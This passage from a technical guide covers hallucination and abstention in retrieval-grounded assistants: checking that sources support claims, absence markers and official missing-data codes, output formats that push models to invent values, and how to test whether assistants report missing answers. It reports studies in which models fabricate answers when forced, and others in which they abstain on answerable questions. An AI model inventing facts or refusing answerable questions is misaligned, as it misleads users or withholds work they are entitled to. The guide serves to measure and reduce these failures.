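The regulation entails the first claim. A checker that looks for shared words might accept the second, because the consultant's table contains both "Article 12" and "S-4.2". But the table entails only that the consultant pairs them. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns about this kind of superficial overlap and proposes comparing each name in the answer with the evidence. Even then, the evidence has to show that the regulator made the link. Finding the regulator's name somewhere in the documents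 isn't enough, since the guidance contains it.

Splitting a sentence can also introduce errors. "The standard dose for adults is 100 mg" must not become "the standard dose is 100 mg", because the source may give a lower dose for children. A checker's errors add up over a long answer. If it judges each claim correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 40% of answers with ten claims.

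Dassen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B judge whether cited documents supported the claims in AI-written reports, and two people judged 100 of the same cases. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's average kappa with the human verdicts was 0.68, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.71. The model therefore agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with each other, but even people often disagree about whether a source supports a claim.

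### Support is not the same as use

An entailment check shows that a source supports a claim, but not that the model got the claim from the source. The model may have written the claim first and added the citation afterwards, as Wallat and colleagues showed.

Whether an assistant read the cited document or answered from memory may not matter to a reader who only wants to verify the claim, but it matters when the documents change. Suppose the regulator amends Article 12 to exempt small firms. An assistant that reads the article will report the exemption, whereas one that answers from memory may repeat the old rule and cite the new text. A developer can test this by editing a document and asking the same question again. If the edit changes the evidence but the answer stays the same, the model was not relying on that document.

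Other methods look inside the model. *HART* (2026) describes two. LRP4RAG works backwards through the model's layers to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. LUMINA compares signs that the model is using the retrieved documents with signs that it is using its own knowledge. *LUMINA* (Yeh et al., 2026) reports tests on four open models. On HalluRAG, a collection of hallucinated and sound answers, LUMINA beat earlier methods of this type by up to 13% in AUC. These methods predict hallucinations from the balance between the documents and the model's own knowledge, but a high AUC does not prove that they measure that balance correctly.

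### FACTUM's four scores

FACTUM uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a citation is unsupported. It focuses on the activity as the model writes the citation number, such as the "1" in "[Source: 1]".

At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers that represents what it has computed so far. Each of its layers changes this list in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other positions, including the retrieved documents. The feed-forward step then transforms the result, and researchers often regard it as the place where the model applies what it learned in training. Both steps work by addition:

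new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update

Dassen and colleagues calculate four scores from these quantities:

- **Contextual alignment** measures how similar the model's representation of the citation is to its representation of the document text, giving more weight to the text that receives more attention.
- **Attention sink usage** is the share of attention that goes to the very first position in the input. Models often direct attention there when they have a long text to process, and the researchers suspect that this helps them combine information.
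- **Parametric force** is the size of the feed-forward update.
- **Pathway alignment** measures whether the attention and feed-forward updates point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

This example uses two numbers per update, though real updates contain thousands. If the attention update is (3, 4) and the feed-forward update is (4, 3), the parametric force is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The pathway alignment is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the updates point in almost the same direction. If the feed-forward update were (4, −3), the parametric force would still be 5, but the alignment would be 0.

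The researchers had two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, write reports from up to 15 documents each. The 70B model judged 93 of the smaller model's 301 citations and 107 of the larger model's 572 to be unsupported. For the larger model, an attention score alone produces 1,024 measurements per citation, one for each of the 32 attention units in each of 32 layers. With so few citations, a classifier could easily fit chance patterns in that many measurements, so the researchers condensed each score into a single number before training their classifiers.

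They compared FACTUM with ReDeEP, an earlier method that also measures reliance on documents and memory, and with perplexity, a simple measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own output. The figures below for FACTUM and ReDeEP both come from logistic regression classifiers.

| Model | Method | AUC | Flags that were right (%) | Unsupported citations caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
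| Llama 3.2 3B | Perplexity | 0.638 | 37 | 74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ReDeEP | 0.668 | 41 | 64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | FACTUM | 0.715 | 48 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | 0.670 | 24 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ReDeEP | 0.536 | 20 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FACTUM | 0.737 | 33 | 69 |

FACTUM had the highest AUC for both models, but on the larger one a third of its flags were right, compared with 19% for random flagging, and it missed almost a third of the unsupported citations. Dassen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 37.5%, which compares FACTUM's AUC of 0.737 with 0.536, the worst result for the earlier method, ReDeEP. With another type of classifier, ReDeEP reached 0.613 on the same model. FACTUM's improvement over perplexity, which needs no training, is 10%.

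In both models, supported citations tended to have a higher parametric force than unsupported ones. This is evidence against the idea that unsupported citations come mainly from too much reliance on memory. Dassen and colleagues take the difference to mean that the model's knowledge helps it confirm what it reads.

They also propose that the two steps reinforce each other in small models and contribute separately in larger ones. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from only two models, and in the larger one, pathway alignment was lower for supported citations with one type of classifier but higher with the other two. The researchers did not change any of the scores while a model was running, so the results don't show that any of them causes good or bad citations.

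FACTUM also can't distinguish whether the model used a document or the document merely supports the claim, because its training labels record only support. If the model states a fact from memory and then adds a citation, the citation counts as correct as long as the document agrees. We would expect high parametric force in correct citations if this happened often. FACTUM needs access to the model's internal activity, so outside developers can't apply it to closed models such as Claude or GPT.

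## How an assistant can state that nothing was found

An assistant can report a failed search in a sentence such as "I could not find this". A person will understand it, but software may not, because a model can word the sentence in many ways and may add a guess after it. An absence marker is a fixed value, such as `not_in_collection`, in a set place in the output. A program can count these markers, pass the marked questions to a specialist, or keep unsupported answers out of a company's records. The marker is more useful if it also gives the reason, since "not found" can describe different situations.

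### What "not found" can mean

| Situation | Evidence the assistant needs |
|---|---|
| The retrieved passages contain no answer | The passages themselves |
| The whole collection contains no answer | A check of every document, or a search known to miss very little |
| A complete official register has no such entry | An exact lookup in the current edition, and the issuer's word that the register is complete |
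| Only an advisory answer exists | The advisory passage, and evidence that there is no official answer |
| Sources conflict | Passages that give incompatible answers to the same question |
| The question does not apply | A rule or definition that excludes the case |

A model alone can report only on the passages it received. In the SNOMED CT experiment by Born and colleagues, a model's rejection of all five candidate codes would not show whether another code in the register fit. To report on a whole collection, the assistant also needs to know which documents the search covered and how often the search misses relevant material.

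Conflicts are easy to overlook because each source supports its own answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a software gate that replaces poorly supported answers with the word ABSTAIN. The gate uses three scores between 0 and 1: how well three attempts at the answer agree (A), how stable the answer is when the question is reworded (P), and how many of its words appear in the supplied text (C). It blocks the answer if

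1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

On ten questions with two contradictory sources, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each gave seven answers that passed the gate. In these answers, the models picked one source and repeated it consistently. The three scores for these answers were at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26. An answer with all three minimum scores would get 1 − 1.39/3 ≈ 0.54, just under the limit.

Simply instructing the two models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all of these errors, though each model then also declined one of ten answerable questions. The models are old and the test was tiny, but any gate that checks only consistency and overlap with one source can't detect that another source disagrees. Users also can't tell from the word ABSTAIN whether the evidence was missing or contradictory.

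### When a failed search shows that nothing exists

An assistant that finds no mapping can conclude that none exists only if it searched an up-to-date copy of a register that contains every mapping, using a method that would find any entry. An exact lookup in the current edition of a complete register meets these conditions, but a search through ordinary documents may meet none of them.

The better a collection covers its users' questions, the weaker a failed search is as evidence that the collection lacks an answer. Suppose a search finds the right passage 90% of the time when the collection contains one. If 50 out of 100 questions have an answer in the collection, the search misses 5 of those answers and correctly finds nothing for the other 50 questions, so 5 of its 55 failed searches, or 9%, are misleading. If 90 of the 100 questions have an answer, the search misses 9 and correctly finds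 nothing for 10, so almost half of the failed searches are misleading.

Some official records are never complete. As *Synthetic Hospital* points out, a real patient's chart contains only what clinicians documented. The absence of a diagnosis from the chart therefore doesn't show that the patient is free of the disease.

In the Article 12 example, the publisher of Standard S could have issued an official mapping even if the regulator never did. An assistant would therefore need complete lists from both to rule out every official mapping.

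### Official codes for a missing answer

Several organisations already publish codes for missing answers. An early one comes from entity linking, the task of matching names in a text to entries in a database. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Proposed Task Description for Knowledge-Base Population at TAC 2012* (2012) tells the systems being evaluated to answer NIL if a name has no entry. They give each missing person, organisation or place its own numbered code, such as NIL0021, and reuse that code wherever the same entity appears.

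The database came from an October 2008 copy of Wikipedia, so NIL was the right answer for a company founded in 2010, even if it was famous by 2012. In another task in the same evaluation, NIL meant that the documents gave no new information about, for example, a person's employers. Systems attached no source or confidence score to this second kind of NIL, so a reader could not tell how thorough the search had been.

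NIST also runs the National Vulnerability Database, which labels software vulnerabilities with types of weakness from CWE, a catalogue maintained by MITRE. NIST's *NVD CWE Slice* defines two placeholders. NVD-CWE-noinfo means that there is too little information to classify the vulnerability, so further details might make classification possible. NVD-CWE-Other means that the weakness falls outside the part of CWE that the database uses. The full catalogue may still have a suitable entry, so an assistant would be wrong to take this label to mean "CWE has no such category".

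HL7, the organisation behind the FHIR standard for exchanging health records, provides a longer list. Its *DataAbsentReason* (2019) defines 15 codes that explain why a value is missing, and its *FHIR Extensions Pack* provides a standard way to attach them to a record. For example, `unknown` means that a value should exist but is not known, while `not-applicable` means that no proper value exists, as with the last menstrual period of a male patient.

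Two of the other codes cover problems that assistants also have. The code `error` covers technical failures. An assistant needs a similar code because it has not searched anything if its index is offline. The code `masked` means that privacy or security rules hide the value, and HL7 warns that using it may itself breach confidentiality. An assistant that reports a hidden document similarly reveals that the document exists. HL7's list has no code for conflicting sources or for an answer that is only advisory, so assistants need their own markers for these.

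The official map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, uses labels to mark concepts that have no ICD-10 code. According to SNOMED International's *Map Data Sets*, one label marks concepts that "cannot be classified with available data", for example because they lack a detail that ICD-10 requires. Other labels mark ambiguous concepts and ambiguous guidance from the World Health Organization. An assistant that finds such a label can cite the official map for the lack of a code, which is much better evidence than a failed search.

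Even these labels need careful reading. The National Library of Medicine's *Mapping SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Technical Specifications* (2025) describes the American version of the map. Some conditions need two ICD-10-CM codes, so the map can have one group of rows for the main code and another for an additional code. Iron deficiency anaemia needs only one code, but its map includes the second group because a more specific form of the condition needs two. The default row in that group has no code and is labelled "cannot be classified". A program that read only this row would wrongly report that ICD-10-CM has no code for iron deficiency anaemia.

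### Forms that demand an answer

A model that admits in prose that it has no answer may invent one when the output format requires a value. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave 13 models social media posts with like and reply counts but no reply text, and asked how people were reacting. The models answered in one of three formats: prose, JSON fields that accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, or JSON fields that required a real value. Any specific description of the replies was invented. The table gives the share of answers that contained such a description.

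| Model | Prose (%) | JSON with a way out (%) | JSON without one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

The format affected GPT-5.5 the most. It invented reactions only once in 40 prose answers, but every time the form required them. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused to fill in the strict form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose, which is honest, but a program that expects JSON could not read the reply.

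Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, but the results support this for only some of the models. Eight of the nine open models already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the form could not raise that rate much. The comparison is also imperfect because a language model judged the prose answers, while ordinary code scored the JSON.

Telling models not to guess did not work reliably. Usman added an instruction against inferring reactions and tested six models on the strict form, ten times each. The instruction made no difference for four of them, including GPT-5.5.

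A second test used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. With the strict form, GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented one in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available". A fixed list allows such an answer only if the developer adds an option for it.

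Claude Opus 4.8 instead returned its own small JSON object, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman calls this a structured refusal. It is almost an absence marker, but the developer's software would not be designed to receive it. When the researcher supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

Developers may create strict forms without intending to. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *API rejects valid JSON schema*, quotes documentation that says every field must be required. A developer can still let a field accept null, JSON's standard empty value, but has to add that option explicitly. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells models to fill required fields with a default value if they can't find the real one. For a field with a fixed list of choices, the default is normally the first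 value on the list. An assistant that followed this rule in the Article 12 example would return the first control in Standard S.

### Code lists with and without "none"

Some systems enforce a format while the model writes. At each step, the software removes every possible next piece of text that the format forbids and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 100%.

In a simplified example, a model assigns 6% to control S-4.2, 3% to all other controls together, 1% to the word "None", and 90% to a sentence that begins "The documents do not". If the software permits only control numbers, S-4.2 rises from 6% to 67%, and the model cannot abstain. If the software also permits "None", S-4.2 still gets 60% and "None" only 10%, because most of the probability of abstaining was on the sentence that the software blocks.

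In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) measured the effect of such restrictions on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models received 200 requests in English and Korean, and had to pick one of ten software tools or answer "None". Each request appeared twice, once with the right tool on the list and once without it.

Restricting the output to the ten names and "None" helped the models pick the right tool when there was one. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model in English, accuracy rose from 33.8% to 45.0%. But when no tool was right, accuracy fell significantly in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and did not rise significantly in the other two.

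The restricted answers also had to fit on one line, which explains some of the losses. For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit alone lowered the accuracy of "None" answers by 20.0 points, and the restriction then restored 19.5, largely by making unreadable answers readable. For the largest model in English, the one-line limit made no difference, but the restriction lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 48.2%. The losses were strongly related to the share of probability that the restriction removed when that share was above about half, but had no clear relation to it below that.

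Even systems designed to choose from a list have trouble when the wrong options are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three decision models, TypeSafe AI's Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The models correctly chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time when all the other options were random and wrong, but 79% to 88% of the time when the options were related passages that didn't contain the answer.

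The models did much worse on court cases in which none of the listed articles of a human rights convention had been violated, choosing "none of the above" in only 7% to 37% of them. Some errors may reflect poor legal judgement rather than reluctance to choose that option. Still, a retrieval-grounded assistant usually faces plausible wrong options, because its search picks the candidates that most resemble the question.

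A model can be highly confident even when the right answer is not on the list. When Munot removed both the correct options and "none of the above", Jev and d1 still chose something from every list, and their average confidence ranged from 49% to 87% across the tests. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that answer questions about videos. The models' confidence barely changed when the researchers removed the right answer, and they gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero.

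The wording of the marker matters too. Tam, Wu and colleagues (*None of the Above, Less of the Right*, 2025) replaced the correct option in exam questions with a statement that no option was right. GPT-4o mini chose this statement 47.6% of the time when it was worded "None of the above", but 37.6% when it was worded "Answer not found". For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 32.3% and 13.4%. These models are old, but the gaps are large enough that developers should compare several wordings.

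Training can help, but it can also reduce accuracy when one of the other options is correct. Tam and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model on pairs of right and wrong answers, which raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was correct. When "None of the above" was a wrong option, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%.

Asking a model first whether any candidate matches, and only then which one, involves a similar trade-off. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) describes a system that links names in historical documents to Wikidata, a public database. With this two-step method, the system recognised more of the names that had no entry. Where few names lacked an entry, however, it reported too many existing entries as missing.

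### An output format for Article 12

A simple output format for the question about Article 12 could have these fields:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| `status` | `found`, `not_in_passages`, `not_in_collection`, `not_in_register`, `conflict`, `not_applicable` or `error` |
| `official_control` | A control number from Standard S, or null |
| `advisory_control` | A control number from Standard S, or null |
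| `evidence` | The passages that support the status or a control, or an empty list |
| `searched` | The documents or registers that the search covered |

If the assistant has read all three documents in full, the correct output is:

```json
{
  "status": "not_in_collection",
  "official_control": null,
  "advisory_control": "S-4.2",
  "evidence": ["Consultant's table, row for Article 12"],
  "searched": [
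    "Regulation",
    "Regulator's guidance",
    "Consultant's table"
  ]
}
```

If the assistant had seen only a few passages, the status would have to be `not_in_passages`. The status can't be `not_in_register`, because none of the three documents is a complete list of the regulator's mappings. The consultant's suggestion has its own field, so a program that reads only `official_control` gets null and won't treat S-4.2 as the regulator's choice. A real system should also record the edition of each document and the date of the search.

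The status field comes first so that the model must output whether an official answer was found before it outputs any control numbers. This order is based on asking two questions in separate prompts, but the gain from that method may not carry over to the order of fields in a single answer.

Ordinary code should fill in `searched` from the search log, since the model may lack information about what the search covered. The code can also reject any output that lists an official control with a status other than `found`, or that has the status `found` but no official control. It should accept `not_in_register` only after an exact lookup in a register that the developer has confirmed to be complete and current. These rules would not catch an output with the status `found` that lists the consultant's S-4.2 as the official control, so the system also needs an entailment check of the cited passage.

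## How to test whether absence is reported

An absence marker is useful only if the assistant outputs it when the answer is missing and not otherwise. To measure this, a developer needs canary questions, whose answers are known to be missing from the document collection, and comparable questions that the collection answers.

### Removing the answer

The simplest way to get comparable questions is to ask the same question twice:

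1. Choose a question that the assistant answers correctly from the collection.
2. Remove the text that supports the answer, and update the search index.
3. Confirm that the answer is gone.
4. Ask the question again in a new session.

The wording stays the same, so if the output changes and the change persists over several repeats, the missing text is the likely cause.

It is hard to confirm that a collection no longer contains an answer, because another document may repeat the fact or two remaining passages may imply it. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) describe a thorough check in *DeclineCraft*, which tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The collection held wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, and the 300 unanswerable questions concerned features from pages created later. The researchers had a language model that had not written the questions read the older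 passages most relevant to each question and those most relevant to the missing fact, and reject the question if either set revealed the answer. Searching for the fact too is sensible because the passage that states an answer may share few words with the question. The researchers then reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand and dropped 21 malformed ones. They also dropped questions with words such as "new" or "recently", which would have hinted that the subject was too recent for the collection.

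The answer may also be in the model's parametric memory. To check for this, Thakur and colleagues asked the models the same questions without any documents. A developer can avoid the problem by testing with invented facts, which no model can have learned in training.

Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, show why the labels in a published test also need checking. They selected 10,000 questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, about half of them labelled unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about one in ten of the questions labelled unanswerable. GPT-6 Luna then compared these answers with the passages, without seeing the labels, and accepted over 90% of them as supported. Either many of these questions do have an answer or GPT-6 Luna was too lenient, and the study does not settle which. A person should therefore read the apparent failures before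 anyone relies on the count.

### A test set for Article 12

In the fictional example, the regulator has never linked its regulation to Standard S, so the tester first has to invent an answerable version. Suppose the tester writes a regulator's table that maps Article 12 to control S-4.6, while the consultant's table still suggests S-4.2. If the assistant then gives S-4.2 as the official control, the tester can tell that it probably used the consultant's table.

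In every version, the user asks which control the regulator currently maps to Article 12, and the collection includes the regulation and the guidance. For each version, the table shows the rest of the collection and the correct output.

| Version | Also in the collection | `status` | `official_control` | `advisory_control` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer present | The regulator's current table and the consultant's table | `found` | S-4.6 | S-4.2 |
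| Answer removed | Nothing | `not_in_collection` | null | null |
| Advisory only | The consultant's table | `not_in_collection` | null | S-4.2 |
| Outdated | A regulator's table marked as withdrawn | `not_in_collection` | null | null |
| Broader category | A regulator's table that links the whole chapter containing Article 12 to the whole of section S-4 | `not_in_collection` | null | null |
| Conflict | Two current regulator's tables, one with S-4.6 and one with S-4.9 | `conflict` | null | null |
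| Complete list | The regulator's complete, current list of mappings, with no entry for Article 12 | `not_in_register` | null | null |
| Failed search | The regulator's current table, which the search does not return | `not_in_passages` | null | null |

The outdated version is hard because the right body issued the mapping and the text names a control. The assistant should mention the withdrawn table in the `evidence` field without presenting its control as current. In the broader version, the assistant may be inclined to pick a plausible control from section S-4, which would turn a real official link into an invented mapping.

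Another version can change S-4.6 to S-4.9 in the regulator's table, to see whether the answer changes too. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) uses this approach for AI agents that analyse data, with an original, a withdrawn and an altered version of each data set. With the data withdrawn, Claude Opus 5.5 still gave the original answer in 85% of runs. When the question offered the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", that share fell to 37%, and the model chose the option in 59%. It never chose the option when the original data were present. With only 18 tasks, the exact figures are uncertain, but a test without a way to abstain would clearly have exaggerated the problem.

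### Two error rates

The answer-when-absent rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the assistant answers, and the false abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. The table shows both rates for three imaginary assistants, each tested on 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions.

| Assistant | Answerable: answered / abstained | Unanswerable: answered / abstained | Answer-when-absent rate (%) | False abstention rate (%) | Right decisions overall (%) |
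|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 / 2 | 60 / 40 | 60 | 2 | 69 |
| B | 50 / 50 | 12 / 88 | 12 | 50 | 69 |
| C | 92 / 8 | 12 / 88 | 12 | 8 | 90 |

A and B make the same number of right decisions, although A invents answers and B withholds them. B and C have the same answer-when-absent rate, but B withholds answers to half of the questions it could answer. Neither rate shows whether the answers to answerable questions are correct, so a tester also needs to measure the accuracy of the answers given.

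False abstention rates vary a lot between models. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of answering from retrieved text, reports 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.5% for GPT-5, though both models are now old. Attempts to prevent invented answers can raise the rate. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt caused 272 new abstentions on answerable questions across 13 models. In 76% of these cases, the model's answer without the example had scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

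Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, ran a paired test on newer models. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers about the Arctic, each with an option to abstain. They then made a second version of each question by replacing the right answer with a wrong one. Each model answered both versions three times.

| Model | False abstention rate (%) | Answer-when-absent rate (%) | Rise in abstention after removal (points) |
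|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 25.9 | 11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 53.1 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 52.5 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 89.7 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 91.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 97.9 | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 98.5 | 1.5 |

ChatGPT Astra had the best answer-when-absent rate, mostly because it abstained often overall. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

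These rates don't carry over to retrieval-grounded assistants. The models had no documents, so they may often have abstained, reasonably, because they did not know the answer. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, with no expert review. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also deletes right answers from multiple-choice tests, but it found much lower answer-when-absent rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 17% on a reading comprehension test to 54% on a medical exam with images.

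### Reading the output

The simplest way for a program or a person to recognise abstentions is to look for an exact marker. Sekharan and colleagues told their models to output `[]` if the passage had no answer. Their program checks for this marker before it cleans up the text for comparison with the reference answers. The order matters because the standard clean-up deletes punctuation and articles. If a model correctly answers "A" to a question about blood groups, the clean-up leaves nothing, and a program that checked afterwards would record an abstention.

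The same program also counts an empty or missing output as an abstention, so an assistant that crashes on every unanswerable question would get a perfect score on those questions. The `error` status in the Article 12 format avoids this problem.

With a structured format, the reader can check the output against a schema, a description of the permitted fields and values. An output that passes may still contradict itself. If its status is `not_in_collection` but it gives S-4.2 as the official control, it is safest to count it as an answer, because other software may use the control. A schema check can also reject a genuine abstention because it has the wrong form, such as the JSON object that Claude Opus 4.8 made up when a form gave it no way to abstain.

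Free-text answers usually need a language model as judge, with clear rules for borderline cases. Thakur and colleagues distinguish an abstention from a premise denial, which is an unsupported claim that something does not exist. When asked about copper horse armour, which was too new for the collection, Qwen3 32B replied that the armour was not a recognised item in the game and would give no protection. The corresponding error for Article 12 is to report that the regulator has issued no mapping when the only evidence is that the assistant's documents contain none.

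A study's conclusions can depend on which responses it counts as abstentions. When Thakur and colleagues counted only admissions of missing knowledge, turning on step-by-step reasoning without retrieval made 8 of 13 models abstain significantly less often. Their findings about reasoning changed when they also counted premise denials. Their judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 responses, and most of the disagreements involved an abstention followed by a premise denial.

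The judge should normally read only the final answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to abstain. After training, the model's reasoning identified the missing information in 77.8% of unanswerable questions, but the model abstained in only 63.6%. A judge that also read the reasoning could mistake some of the remaining answers for abstentions.

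Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort the measured rate at which an assistant answers unanswerable questions when that rate is low. Suppose a judge misreads 10% of abstentions as answers and 5% of answers as abstentions, and an assistant answers 10 of 100 unanswerable questions and abstains on 90. On average, the judge will count 9 of the abstentions and 9.5 of the answers as answers, so the measured rate is 18.5% instead of 10%. An assistant that abstained on all 100 questions would have a measured rate of 10%.

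If *a* is the share of abstentions misread as answers and *b* is the share of answers misread as abstentions, the tester can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, this gives (0.185 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.10. The tester has to estimate *a* and *b* separately for each assistant, using human-labelled outputs, because a judge may make more errors on one assistant's phrasing than on another's.

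### A penalty for wrong answers

Since right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, Kalai and colleagues proposed deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and an abstention earns 0. If the assistant's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Answering is at least as good as abstaining if this is zero or more:

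p − k + kp ≥ 0

p(1 + k) ≥ k

p ≥ k/(k + 1)

With k = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5, and one with a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5. The value of k should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. A developer who considers an invented official mapping nine times as bad as a right answer is good would set k at 9, which requires 90% confidence.

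### Canary questions in three commercial systems

In August 2026, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires applied this scoring to retrieval products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*. They took 1,000 factual questions, collected one web page for each and uploaded the same pages to all three systems. For 18 questions, the page turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions as canaries and ran all 1,000 questions three times, which gave 54 canary trials per system.

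Any answer to a canary lost 4 points in the main analysis, even if it was factually correct, because the system was supposed to answer from the documents. The table gives the average score per question for three values of k.

| System | Model | Right when answering (%) | Abstained on all questions (%) | Canary trials answered | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 4 | Score, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
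| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 11.1 | 9 (16.7%) | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 3.3 | 12 (22.2%) | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 0.2 | 53 (98.1%) | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |

The three systems were almost equally accurate when they answered, but Google's answered nearly every canary. Of its 53 canary answers, 33 were factually correct, so ordinary accuracy scoring would have given credit for most of them. But Do Rosario and colleagues suspect, though they did not test this, that the same system would invent answers about private documents, such as contracts, because it would have nothing correct in memory.

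The two error rates are still needed alongside the penalised score. At k = 4, Google's system scored higher than CustomGPT.ai's, although it answered almost six times as many canary trials. Canaries made up only 1.8% of the questions, so answering them lowered Google's score by about 0.07 points per question. CustomGPT.ai's system abstained on almost 10% of the other questions, which lowered its score more. The order could reverse in a collection with many gaps.

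All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though they published their logs and their own product did not get the highest penalised score. The test did not compare the products under equal conditions, because OpenAI's and Google's systems received an instruction to decline if the documents lacked the answer and CustomGPT.ai's did not. This difference makes CustomGPT.ai's low canary rate more impressive. The systems ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models have since appeared.

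The evidence that the answers were absent could be stronger. Do Rosario and colleagues infer this from the page collected for each question, but one of the other 999 pages might contain the answer. If so, a few of the correct canary answers may not be failures, though the 20 wrong ones from Google's system probably still are.

The small number of canaries is a more serious problem. Asking the same 18 questions three times does not give 54 independent tests, and the number of canaries each system answered varied by at most one between runs. CustomGPT.ai's system answered 3 of the 18 questions and OpenAI's answered 4, a difference too small to rank the two. The paper treats the 54 trials as independent and gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 29% for CustomGPT.ai's rate. With 3 failures in 18 questions, an exact interval is about 4% to 41%. Google's result differs so much from the other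 two that 18 questions are enough to show the difference.

### How little a clean test proves

Suppose an assistant correctly abstains in all 60 trials of a canary test. If its true answer-when-absent rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^60. For r = 5%, that is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so a clean result would be unlikely but possible. The highest rate that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time is:

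r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials approximates this upper limit. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

If the 60 trials are 20 questions asked three times, and the assistant responds the same way each time, the test gives only as much information as 20 trials, and the limit rises to 14%. Repeats are still useful for measuring how consistent the assistant is. Wilcox and colleagues handled them properly by estimating uncertainty from random samples of whole questions, keeping all the responses to each question together.

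Comparing two assistants takes even more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 16.7% and 22.2%, a developer would need roughly 800 different canaries per system, assuming the systems' errors are unrelated. The canaries should also vary in kind, since 800 questions about missing rows in one table show little about how an assistant handles outdated or conflicting documents.

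### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is one of two public benchmarks that test abstention on a larger scale. It combines 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. For some maths and science questions, it uses the removal method, pairing the original with a copy that lacks the information before the final question. The benchmark also contains answerable questions, so, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out, a model can't score well by abstaining on everything.

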